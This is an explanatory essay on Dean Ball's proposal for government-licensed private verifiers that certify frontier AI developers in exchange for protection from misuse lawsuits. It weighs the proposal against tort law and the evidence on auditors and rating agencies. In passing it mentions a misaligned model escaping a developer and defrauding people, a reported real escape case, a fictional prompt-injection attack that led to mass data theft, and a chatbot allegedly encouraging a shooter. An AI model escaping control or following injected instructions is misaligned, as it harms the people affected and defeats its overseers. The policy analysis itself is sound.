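# Dean Ball's private governance proposal: licensed verifiers and liability protection for AI developers

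## What problem is the proposal meant to solve, and where did the idea come from?

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean W. Ball (2025) proposed that government license private bodies, called verifiers, to set safety and security standards for the companies that build the most capable AI models and to audit them once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that joined and passed would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers do to other people by misusing its models.

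Ball wrote the paper while he held posts at Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit; the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University; and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He then advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where, according to his own *Biography*, he was the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan. Since July 6, 2026, he has headed Strategic Futures, a policy team at OpenAI. He announced the move in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional*.

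### A fraud, and who pays for it

Suppose a customer uses an AI model to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, a figure Ball uses. If the law punishes only the misuse, police and prosecutors have to pursue every case, while the developer has little or no obligation to act, even though it could have watched for suspicious accounts or trained the model to refuse. Ball thought it unjust to leave that whole burden to law enforcement and the taxpayer. He wanted developers to carry some of it, and his proposal is about how they should do so.

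American law already offers a remedy, the tort suit. A tort is a wrongful act that injures another person or their property, and the injured person can sue for compensation. The fraudster has clearly committed a tort but may be abroad or have no money, so the victims sue the developer, which is in the United States and can pay. Their most likely claim is negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it did less than a careful developer would have done (for example, it had no way of noticing an account that sent thousands of near-identical pleas for money), that this failure caused their losses, and that fraud of this kind was a foreseeable result. A judge and jury would decide what "careful" meant only after the harm had occurred, and another court could decide differently. Ball thought it almost certain that some form of tort liability already applies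 to AI developers for at least some harms, with the details left for courts or legislatures to settle.

A safe harbor blocks the victims' negligence claim, even if they could have proved ordinary carelessness, as long as the developer held a valid certificate when the fraud took place and met the statute's other conditions. Legislatures can write a safe harbor as an affirmative defense, which means the victims make their case in the usual way and the developer then has to prove that it qualified for the protection. If it can't, the case continues as if there were no safe harbor.

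A rebuttable presumption gives the developer less. The court starts from the assumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, and the victims may overturn that assumption with evidence. Imagine they obtain internal messages showing that staff had flagged the fraudster's account weeks earlier and then forgot about it. Under a presumption, those messages could win the case. Under Ball's full safe harbor they would matter only if they showed something worse than ordinary negligence, since he would deny protection to developers who were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. (The fraudster stays liable, and open to prosecution, under every version.)

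### The setting in early 2025

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, had shaped the argument. It would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Ball read it as governing AI through negligence law, with developers answering in court for what their customers did. His reading fits the bill's standard of care, but under the final text the state attorney general, not the injured people, would have brought the suits the bill created.

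Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, saying that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. The veto left ordinary tort law unchanged. Victims of a fraud could still sue a developer, but nobody knew how such a suit would end. Ball wanted to replace this status quo because he thought courts were a poor place to set the rules for a technology with so many uses.

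Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI, and President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's main executive order on the subject in January 2025. Most of the legislative activity was in the states, so Ball designed a system that either a state or the federal government could adopt. His verifiers would work across state lines so that developers wouldn't face different compliance rules in each state. He still preferred a federal law. In the fraud example, the victims of one scheme may live in thirty states, and a developer protected from liability in only one of them could still be liable in the others.

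Ball argued against relying on an ordinary government agency, partly because of lobbying. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and many others, and he expected them all to press a single regulator for rules that slow it down. He also pointed to funding problems at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips. The bureau has had support from both parties for that work but, in his account, still lacks the money and computer systems to do it properly. His argument about talent was more qualified, as he conceded that the British and American AI safety institutes had hired able people.

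Ball gave a deeper reason in Hyperdimensional when he joined Fathom. He argued that nobody yet knows how to govern AI. There were no agreed methods for testing whether a system is safe or reliable, and he did not want government, which can fine and imprison people, to enforce rules toward goals it could not define. Private bodies could try approaches and drop them. He admitted that this means trusting the AI field to play a part in governing itself, and called that a risk worth taking. His argument supports experimentation more strongly than it supports private experimentation in particular, since a public agency can also run pilots if its legislature allows it.

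### Regulatory markets

Ball credited the structure of his proposal to Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and regulation, and Jack Clark. Their *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* first appeared as a preprint in December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI. Ball quoted the expanded 2023 version, and the law journal *Jurimetrics* has since published the latest one, *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Clark later co-founded Anthropic. Ball noted in a footnote that his proposal would cover that company, and it would now cover Ball's employer as well.

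Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to turn a goal such as "no unfair discrimination" into requirements for software. Governments therefore tend to hand the job to industry standards bodies, which have the skill but aren't accountable to voters, even though many of the choices involved are political (how much bias is acceptable, how much risk is worth a gain in efficiency). A regulatory market is meant to split the work, so that government still chooses the goals and private firms compete to find methods.

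It works in three steps. The government first sets the outcomes it wants, either as numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as principles. It then licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve those outcomes. The government continues to audit them and can suspend or revoke their licenses. Finally, it requires every firm in the field to buy the services of one licensed regulator. Each firm chooses its regulator and may switch.

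Hadfield and Clark's model depends on what the private regulators compete over. They want regulators to compete on cost and efficiency and to invest in better tools, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems, but not to compete on how well they protect the public. The outcome targets are meant to prevent that kind of competition, because a regulator that wins clients by being lenient will miss the targets and lose its license, provided the government is checking.

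Their example for frontier AI concerns biological weapons. The government announces a date by which every developer of a frontier model must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which deliberately attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A panel of experts decides which companies deserve a license. At first the panel applies only a general principle, roughly that a licensed company's work should justify high confidence that skilled attackers cannot use the model to help them make toxins. The panel sets numerical standards later, as it learns what the tests can show.

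Clark and Hadfield looked for partial versions of this in other industries, and two of their cases come close. In one, an international program for medical devices, a manufacturer hires a single private auditor, and regulators in five countries accept the report. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, when 14 auditors had full or probationary recognition. Government regulators audit the auditors but also write the standards, so private auditors compete to carry out audits, not to set the rules.

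England and Wales went further. Since the Legal Services Act of 2007, a public board has approved the bodies that regulate lawyers, and Clark and Hadfield counted nine of them. The nine have competed only weakly and have changed little, because hardly anyone can switch between them. A solicitor who wanted a different regulator would generally have to retrain for a different professional title. Licensing several regulators is therefore not enough to make them compete. The frontier AI industry may have a related problem, since Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three firms in a field are too few to keep several regulators in business and competing.

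### What Ball changed

Ball kept the licensed, competing private regulators but changed most of the rest of the scheme. In his version, joining is voluntary. Clark and Hadfield had written that private regulation of AI should not be "entirely voluntary" and that firms should not have the option of remaining unregulated. They did imagine starting with a voluntary system, with an industry consortium in place of the missing government overseer, but they meant it to lead to a public overseer. Some people think tort law is the more effective and less burdensome way to reduce harm, and Ball made joining voluntary partly so that developers would test that claim by choosing between the two systems.

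Ball's scheme is voluntary, so it offers developers a liability shield as a reward for joining. Hadfield and Clark's proposal needs no such reward because it requires firms to join. The change gives developers bargaining power they lack in the original, where they must meet whatever requirements a legislature passes. Ball's scheme can require only as much as developers will accept in exchange for the shield. If courts turned out to reject misuse suits against developers, the shield would be worth very little.

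Ball sets no measurable outcomes at the start, because the data on real harms did not yet exist. He suggests lawmakers could add them later, for example by counting the incidents of injury or property damage that involve models from the firms each verifier oversees. Hadfield and Clark's bioweapons example also begins without numbers, but in it the government names the result it wants and judges each red-teaming company against it. Ball's licensing commission would look mainly at whether an applicant has the technical ability to carry out the certifications it proposes, and would step in later if a verifier behaved negligently. Hadfield and Clark relied on government-set outcomes to stop private regulators from competing by being lenient, so Ball has to find other ways to prevent this.

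### Three precedents from finance

Supporters of the idea point to finance, where private bodies have long done regulatory work. None of their three main examples gives firms immunity from lawsuits, so the examples are at best precedents for the verifiers, not for the liability protection.

Ball has cited the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees American brokerage firms. It writes rules, examines its members, and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its example shows that a private body can hold real disciplinary power over a rich industry. But FINRA is also close to a monopoly, because a brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join and has no rival organization to switch to if it dislikes the rules.

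Fathom's example is the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private board that writes the accounting rules for American companies. The SEC recognizes those rules as authoritative, and companies with publicly traded shares have to follow them. FASB is a good precedent for private experts writing technical standards under a public agency's oversight. But separate accounting firms check the books, so FASB isn't selling its approval to the companies that have to meet its standards, whereas Ball's verifiers would both write standards and check whether companies meet them. FASB also has no American competitor writing different rules for the same public companies.

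When a commentator asked Ball for an example of a regulatory market that works, he named the Alternative Investment Market (AIM), the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. A company that wants to list its shares there must engage a nominated adviser, a private firm approved by the exchange. The adviser confirms that the company meets the admission rules, continues to oversee it after it lists, and reports breaches to the exchange. Advisers compete for clients. Listing on AIM is optional, so the arrangement resembles Ball's opt-in, in which companies accept a private gatekeeper in return for something valuable. AIM companies get access to investors.

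AIM is the closest of the three to Ball's proposal, but it differs in three important ways. The exchange, itself a business, approves the advisers, whereas a government commission would approve Ball's verifiers. The exchange also writes the rules that the advisers apply, so they compete on service and judgment, while Ball's verifiers would each publish their own standards. Finally, AIM has hundreds of companies, so an adviser can drop a bad client and stay in business. That would be much harder for a verifier whose whole market was a handful of AI developers.

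## How would licensed verifiers and the liability shield work?

Ball's system has seven elements. First, a legislature creates a government commission and authorizes it to license verifiers. Applicants must show technical and legal credibility, and independence from the AI industry.

In a federal version, some of the commission's seats would go to officials whose jobs give them relevant expertise, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress and the president would appoint the rest. States have few such officials, so Ball suggests the attorney general and the heads of public research universities, alongside people chosen by the governor and legislature. He would like the appointees to come from outside government.

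The commission could approve or reject applications, investigate verifiers and the companies they certify, and revoke licenses. It would not write safety standards. To guard against political interference and mission creep, Ball would deny it broad rulemaking authority. He wants the statute to limit the commission to preventing physical injury and property loss. If lawmakers also wanted verifiers to police algorithmic bias, they would have to offer developers matching protection from civil rights suits.

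Ball wants verifiers to be independent of industry, but he also wants the statute to have the commission judge applicants only on technical ability, so a legislature would have to make independence a separate condition. Independence matters because he expects verifiers to hire some of their experts from AI companies, and many of those experts hold shares in the companies. He suggests making staff sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background.

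A developer may ask any licensed verifier for a certificate. In the fraud example, the verifier's published standards might require the developer to monitor for suspicious accounts, and the yearly audit would check that the monitoring works. A developer can leave at any time, but it then loses the shield. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the offer was "all upside" for developers, since the worst outcome is that they choose to leave.

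The third element is the liability shield. The fourth is relicensing, in which the commission periodically audits each verifier and decides whether to renew its license.

The remaining elements take protection away. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent cannot use the shield. Ball doesn't say who would decide this, but presumably a court would, in the victims' lawsuit. Juries would then still have to decide in some cases whether a certified developer's carelessness was extreme. A verifier can also withdraw protection from a developer that breaks its standards. The commission can revoke the license of a verifier that has been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations. Every developer under that verifier then loses the shield.

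### What the shield covers

Ball's first version, in Hyperdimensional, offered certified developers safe harbor from all tort liability in the state. His paper narrows this to harm from user misuse. Certified developers would still face suits over unsafe buildings and workplace injuries, and claims under consumer protection, civil rights and environmental statutes. They would also remain liable for their own use of their models. If a model escaped during internal testing and began defrauding strangers, certification would not protect the developer from the victims' lawsuits.

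That example was hypothetical when Ball wrote. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who has written with Ball, reports in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a frontier AI company and causing trouble outside has since come to light. His article is the most thorough test of Ball's views on tort.

Limiting the shield to misuse also answers part of an objection from two other tort scholars. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey argue that different uses of AI and different harms need different rules, and that any uniform treatment, including blanket immunity, would usually be unworkable. This objection applies more strongly to a shield from all tort suits.

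It is still unclear whose misuse the shield would cover. Ball refers to "customer misuse" in his abstract, "misuse by others" in the list of elements and "user misuse" later on. Someone who steals a model and commits fraud with it has misused it but was never a customer, so the wording could determine whether the victims have a claim against the developer.

A pending lawsuit may involve both user misuse and a model malfunction, a combination for which Ball's paper has no rule. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A victim's widow says that ChatGPT helped plan the attack and that the First Amendment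 does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the gunman used the chatbot as a planning tool, that is user misuse, and Ball's shield would block an ordinary negligence claim. If the chatbot urged him on, the widow could reply that the model itself malfunctioned.

### Weaker shields that Ball would accept

Ball prefers full protection because it gives developers the strongest reason to join, but he accepts some fallbacks. A legislature could limit the safe harbor to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that size, the developer would get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Courts normally work out damages during a lawsuit, so the statute would have to name a neutral party to estimate them beforehand. Alternatively, the presumption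 could replace the safe harbor for every claim. Ball expects some developers would then decline to join.

The ceiling fits poorly with Ball's other views because it would restore liability for the largest disasters, where he thinks liability deters least. In reply to a commenter on Hyperdimensional, he argued that a catastrophe would bankrupt most AI developers anyway, and that companies tend to ignore risks too large to survive.

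Ramakrishnan accepts much of this but shows that the type of liability matters. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. If the developer must pay however careful it was, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to give up the larger profit. Under negligence, it can avoid paying by persuading a jury that it took reasonable care, which gives it a reason to choose the safer release. A ceiling could therefore still help, as long as developers above it are liable only if they were negligent.

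### Ball's case against tort law

When Ball published the proposal in Hyperdimensional, he ranked tort liability among the most severe risks to AI innovation, though he added that he could be wrong. A year earlier, he would not have counted it among the major ones. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2025, gives his reasons. Software companies had long been hard to sue because tort law deals mostly with physical harm and nobody had settled what careful programming means. Ball thought this protection was failing. He pointed to a suit against Snap over a filter that displayed how fast its users were moving, another against the chatbot company Character.AI over a Florida boy's suicide, and negligence bills advancing in several states.

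Ball was right that more suits would come. By September 2026, OpenAI faced over 50 consumer-harm suits, including 30 new ones over its alleged role in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). We can't tell from the number of suits how courts will decide them, or whether tort law is the wrong tool. Ball gives several arguments that it is.

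Ball mainly compares AI developers to telephone and electricity companies. If someone defrauds thousands of people by phone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. A power company, however, may have to pay when its own badly maintained line starts a fire. Ball expects the rest of the economy to depend on AI in a similar way, with so many uses that no developer could be responsible for every abuse. He points out that many of these protected industries are also among the most heavily regulated in America.

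The comparison with phone companies works for some kinds of misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers, and he finds it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing it. But a model, unlike a phone company, can write the fraudulent message itself, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball himself lists usage monitoring and resistance to manipulation among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. This control is a good reason to treat developers differently from phone companies. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should have no liability at all for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible."

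Ball doubts that limiting negligence to foreseeable harm would exclude any harms when the product is intelligence, which people use in everything they do. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, and starts selling it. He asks whether the seller should be liable for everything that anyone does with intelligence from then on.

The answer is surely no, and negligence law wouldn't automatically hold the seller liable. The victims would have to prove that the seller was careless, and a judge could rule that the seller owed them no duty. Ramakrishnan cites rulings that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid licenses, even though some bad driving is foreseeable. He agrees with Ball that the range of possible misuse is vast, and adds that this makes it hard to insure against. He proposes that courts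 tailor the developer's duty case by case. That could take years and leave developers uncertain in the meantime, so this part of Ball's worry still holds.

Ball also argues that under tort law, judges and juries without technical expertise would set the first real standards for AI, on questions that divide leading experts and in whatever order the lawsuits arrived. He fears that one bad ruling could set American AI back by months in its competition with China. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, replies that judges and juries have long balanced consumer safety against support for a new industry, and that tort law adapted to cyberspace without having to be replaced. Juries may not need to understand a model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan notes that in car-design cases courts look at the manufacturer's policies, release decisions and accident rates, and they could do the same here. But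 he sees a problem with expert witnesses, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access.

Ball makes a better point when he argues that lawsuits set few precedents because most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement. In the Florida suit against Character.AI, the judge refused to dismiss the case, which gave other courts one early ruling to consider. But Ramakrishnan records that it then settled along with four related cases, so no jury decided what a careful chatbot developer would have done.

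Litigation is also expensive. Ball writes that roughly half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines. That difference is a strong argument for a compensation fund, but his proposal doesn't include one, so the victims of a certified developer's ordinary negligence would get nothing from that developer.

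Another complaint is that plaintiffs sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. An American hurt by someone's use of Manus would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm. Anthropic could win by showing that it took reasonable care, but it would still have to pay for its defense. A commenter on Hyperdimensional argued that when a careless developer injures a bystander, one of them has to bear the loss, and the developer is both more to blame and better able to prevent the next injury. Ball replied, without giving figures, that contracts could cover some harms to bystanders and that he suspected the rest were fairly rare.

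The argument that holds up best is that tort law can reward developers for staying silent about dangers. Suppose a developer discovers a very unlikely but disastrous danger that no outside researcher has noticed and that would be expensive to fix. Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that the developer is better off saying nothing, because it can later tell a court that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable. Ramakrishnan reaches much the same conclusion. Careful testing can help show that a company was diligent, but it also gives plaintiffs evidence that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which can bring punitive damages. He finds this especially troubling for AI because society depends so heavily on developers to discover the dangers.

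Ball's shield would weaken this incentive without removing it. A memo showing that managers knew of a danger and ignored it could prove recklessness, which defeats the shield. A verifier with good access might find the danger anyway. Ramakrishnan also wants independent parties to have that access, but he would legally require developers to grant it and would keep liability as well. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks it cannot be the main method, because dangerous capabilities have begun to emerge.

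### Why several verifiers, and why whole companies

Ball observes that Americans distrust monopolies in most things but assume that regulation must have a single provider. He expects rules to grow more complicated and expensive over time, but thinks competition among verifiers would restrain this, since a developer can leave a verifier whose demands have become excessive. Several verifiers could also try different methods, such as using AI agents to monitor compliance, which he doubts a government agency would adopt quickly. Verifiers could specialize too. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, often cannot monitor its use, so that developer would need a standard that isn't built around monitoring.

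Ball also thinks a neutral private body could better help developers exchange information about threats and safeguards. Developers need this information, but antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to share it directly, and they may fear that a government agency would use their secrets against them. Ball notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already runs such an exchange. But a verifier, unlike the Forum, would decide whether developers can be sued, so they might guard their secrets from it much as they would from an agency.

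Lawfare describes a rival plan, which the US executive branch is actively considering, for a single self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Companies could not choose a lenient regulator, but they would also have no alternative if the rules turned out to be bad.

Ball would have verifiers certify companies, not individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for this. SB 1047 and similar proposals covered any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, which was 10^26 operations in SB 1047. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which works through a problem before answering and does better with more time to do so. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Training computation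 is also hard to measure. Regulators would have to decide, for example, whether to count computation used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a training run that failed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using a company's annual spending on AI research to decide which developers a law covers. A voluntary scheme has less need for such a test because developers choose whether to join. The choice between assessing whole companies and assessing individual models matters more for what the verifier inspects. Developers update their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. A company-wide audit can follow these changes. It can also examine models that the company uses only internally and its defenses against sabotage by its own staff.

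### Two developers under one lax verifier

Ball's main safeguard against developers choosing the most lenient verifier is the collective loss of protection. He illustrates it in Hyperdimensional with two fictional developers, Ganthropic and BlopenAI, both certified by ARO, a verifier with a reputation for being lax.

Ganthropic releases a model that is vulnerable to a well-known prompt injection, an attack that slips hostile instructions into the text a model reads. A reliable defense exists, but it takes a lot of computing power, which Ganthropic is short on. Attackers steal the data of hundreds of millions of users. State attorneys general investigate and find that ARO had quietly agreed to let Ganthropic cut corners. ARO loses its license, and both developers lose their liability shields.

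BlopenAI did nothing wrong, but if a customer now uses its model for fraud, the victims can sue BlopenAI for ordinary negligence. BlopenAI can probably get a certificate from another verifier. Ganthropic will find that much harder, since a new verifier would be risking its own license by certifying a client with this record.

It is less clear what happens to the people whose data the attackers stole. In a reply on Hyperdimensional, Ball mentioned that one way to toughen the scheme would be to make developers retroactively liable for the harm that led to a revocation. This implies that in the basic version developers lose protection only from the revocation onward. If so, and if the shield covers this kind of attack at all, the victims would have to prove that Ganthropic was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The secret arrangement with ARO would help them prove it.

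The threat is supposed to work before anything goes wrong. Ganthropic knows that cutting corners could cost it both its shield and its chance of getting another. BlopenAI knows that under ARO its own protection depends on how Ganthropic behaves. Suppose ARO's leniency saves BlopenAI $10 million a year, while a sudden loss of the shield would cost it $100 million. BlopenAI should then move to a stricter verifier once it puts the chance of a revocation above 10% a year. (The figures are invented, but any developer would face a calculation of this kind.)

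The result depends on how willing the commission is to revoke a verifier's license. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. He told a commenter on Hyperdimensional that revocation would be "really expensive" for a state, so the harm would have to be quite bad to justify it. He thought this would make verifiers especially careful about major harms. By the same logic, a verifier that is slack about small frauds is much less likely to lose its license.

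## Would private verifiers hold AI developers to strict standards?

If a commission will revoke licenses only for serious misconduct, verifiers need another reason to be strict in ordinary cases. Ball doesn't say who would fund them, but he wants them to compete on cost, so their customers are presumably the developers they certify. A verifier that refuses to certify a developer may lose that client, and there are few other frontier developers to replace it.

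### Shopping for leniency

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions, and drivers choose which garage to use. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Competition increased leniency most at new garages, which had few regular customers. Each extra competitor, up to about the sixth, made a garage more lenient, so testing can become lenient even in a small market.

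Two differences between the garages in the study and AI verifiers favor Ball's proposal. The garages had little freedom over price, so leniency was one of the few ways they could compete, whereas AI verifiers could charge less or work faster. A commission could also watch five verifiers far more closely than a state can watch 11,000 garages. But competition produced the most leniency on the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, and tests of AI systems leave the tester a lot of discretion.

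Hadfield expects competition to push standards up, as long as the government oversees the verifiers. In *Private Governance*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman, she imagined a verifier that finds a better way to stop models from helping people build biological weapons. It would show the government what it had found and have a commercial reason to point out that its rivals were exaggerating their clients' safety. Freedman expects verifiers to keep bringing the state evidence that the products they certify do less harm than those certified by other verifiers.

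This could work, but only if the government acts on what it learns. Suppose a verifier proves that its expensive new test catches dangers that the others miss. The verifier gains if the commission then requires the others to match it. Otherwise, developers can go to a cheaper verifier and keep the same liability protection. Ball would not give the commission broad rulemaking power, so it would have to raise the standard mainly by threatening the other verifiers' licenses.

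The threat of revocation is also Ball's answer to this objection, since every developer under a verifier that loses its license loses protection too. College accreditation gives some idea of how such a threat works in practice. American colleges need approval from an accreditor, usually a private body, to receive federal funding, and the Department of Education decides which accreditors count. In December 2016, it withdrew recognition from the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), whose former clients included two big for-profit chains that have since closed. The colleges had 18 months to find another accreditor, according to the trade publication Higher Ed Dive. ACICS sued, and a federal judge made the department consider new evidence, according to the department's account of the case. The department restored recognition before the 18 months ran out, then revoked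 it for the final time in August 2022. By then ACICS, which once accredited more than 230 colleges, had about two dozen left, Higher Ed Dive reported.

So governments do sometimes revoke, but it can take nearly six years, and they soften the effects. A grace period would be a serious problem for Ball's proposal. If certified developers had 18 months to switch verifiers with their shields intact, they would risk very little by choosing a lax one. If they lost their shields overnight, the commission would be exposing companies that had done nothing wrong to liability, so it would hesitate to revoke. It would hesitate most over a verifier that had certified most of the industry, and lenient verifiers are the most likely to become that popular.

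The commission therefore needs a smaller penalty that it would be willing to use. The commentator who asked Ball for a working example of a regulatory market has suggested making verifiers post capital that they could lose. The argument is that people discount future income, so a verifier would worry less about losing its license than about losing money it has already put up. The money could also compensate victims. If the statute let the commission take part of the deposit after a minor failure, the commission could punish the verifier without affecting any developer's liability protection. But a large deposit would keep small verifiers out of the market.

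The same commentator would require developers to carry insurance and would end the safe harbor at perhaps $50 million to $70 million in damage, far below the $500 million Ball mentions. Insurers would then have their own money at stake and would charge less to developers with strict verifiers. This would work only if insurers could tell strict verifiers from lax ones. Ball told another commenter that no insurer really wanted to enter this market, because nobody could model the risks.

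### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Ball's limits on staff shareholdings and industry hires address the interests of individual employees, but not the verifier's own income or an auditor's hope of working for the developer later. Freedman would also have the government examine verifiers' finances to check that AI companies haven't funded them and that each could stay in business if it refused to certify a developer. He gives the example of a verifier that must certify four out of five labs to survive, and so will find a way to certify that many.

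The best evidence on this comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor every year since 1996 to measure their emissions. The system barely worked, even though its rules looked strict. No auditor could stay with a plant for more than three years in a row, and the state could strike off a dishonest auditor and void its reports for its other clients. That last rule is close to Ball's collective loss of protection. Auditors still reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary of the trial by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues. Many audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors probably never took them.

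The trial is the subject of Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. It covered 473 plants and put a random half of them under new rules with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- The auditor's fee was fixed in advance and came from a central pool.
- A separate technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements.
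- From the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old rules, 29% of reports falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to make such a false report. The plants then polluted 28% less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research center to which the four economists belong. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state.

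Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were more honest under the new ones. The difference came from their incentives, so Ball's rules about who may work for a verifier may miss most of the problem. He could adopt much of the Gujarat reform. Developers could pay into a common pool, and the commission could hire another team to repeat some of each verifier's tests. Random assignment is harder to adopt because developers could no longer choose their verifiers, which would end most of the competition Ball wants. Duflo and her co-authors tested the four parts of the reform as a package, so nobody knows how well the other three would work without random assignment.

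Credit rating agencies resemble AI verifiers more closely, since a few firms judge large, rich clients who pay them. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate rises automatically when the borrower's rating falls, so each downgrade costs the borrower a known amount. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade the borrower in a given quarter. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. A downgrade typically cost the borrower about $520,000 a year, and losing a liability shield could cost an AI developer far more.

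More competition among the rating agencies seems to have made their ratings worse. Fitch grew from issuing fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch's share grew, the ratings of its two larger rivals, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, rose and became less informative. Where Fitch had a small share, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share. One possible explanation is that an agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits, and competition reduces those profits.

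Being paid by the client isn't always harmful, though. In 1974, Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors to charging the companies it rated. Its ratings then rose to match those of Moody's, which already charged companies, as Jiang, Stanford and Xie found in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012). But *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies made this switch, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. This suggests that the higher ratings were also more informative.

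Hadfield thinks the comparison with rating agencies is unfair. She said on the podcast that the government told companies to get ratings but protected the agencies from liability and did not check how well they did their job. Her regulatory markets depend on such checks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is a partial test, since it increased both oversight of the agencies and their risk of being sued. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found no sign that ratings became more accurate. The agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, apparently to protect themselves. Ahmed, Wang and Xu (2024) found that ratings did get better at predicting defaults, partly because the agencies relied more on companies' financial figures. Herpfer and Maturana, however, found that the agencies favored their clients about as much throughout 2001 to 2016, and that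 large settlements with the US government made no difference. Hadfield is right that oversight matters, but the record suggests it has to be much more intrusive than occasional lawsuits and new disclosure rules.

### Certifying safety with immature tests

The Gujarat reform worked because a second team could go to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. AI safety has few measurements that can be checked this way. If a red team can't get instructions for a toxin out of a model, a team with better methods or more time still might. Without such measurements, leniency is also hard to prove, because a verifier can always say that it used its best judgment.

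When a commenter objected that no existing safety test was good enough to support a certificate, Ball agreed, but said this was much less true than a year earlier. He expected the science to be more mature within about a year. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) still saw little agreement on how to make AI systems safer, beyond broad ideas such as audits and red teaming. They also point out that many AI incidents never become public. If a criminal uses a model to write malware, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, so a verifier's clients could have a clean record because nobody traced the harm to them.

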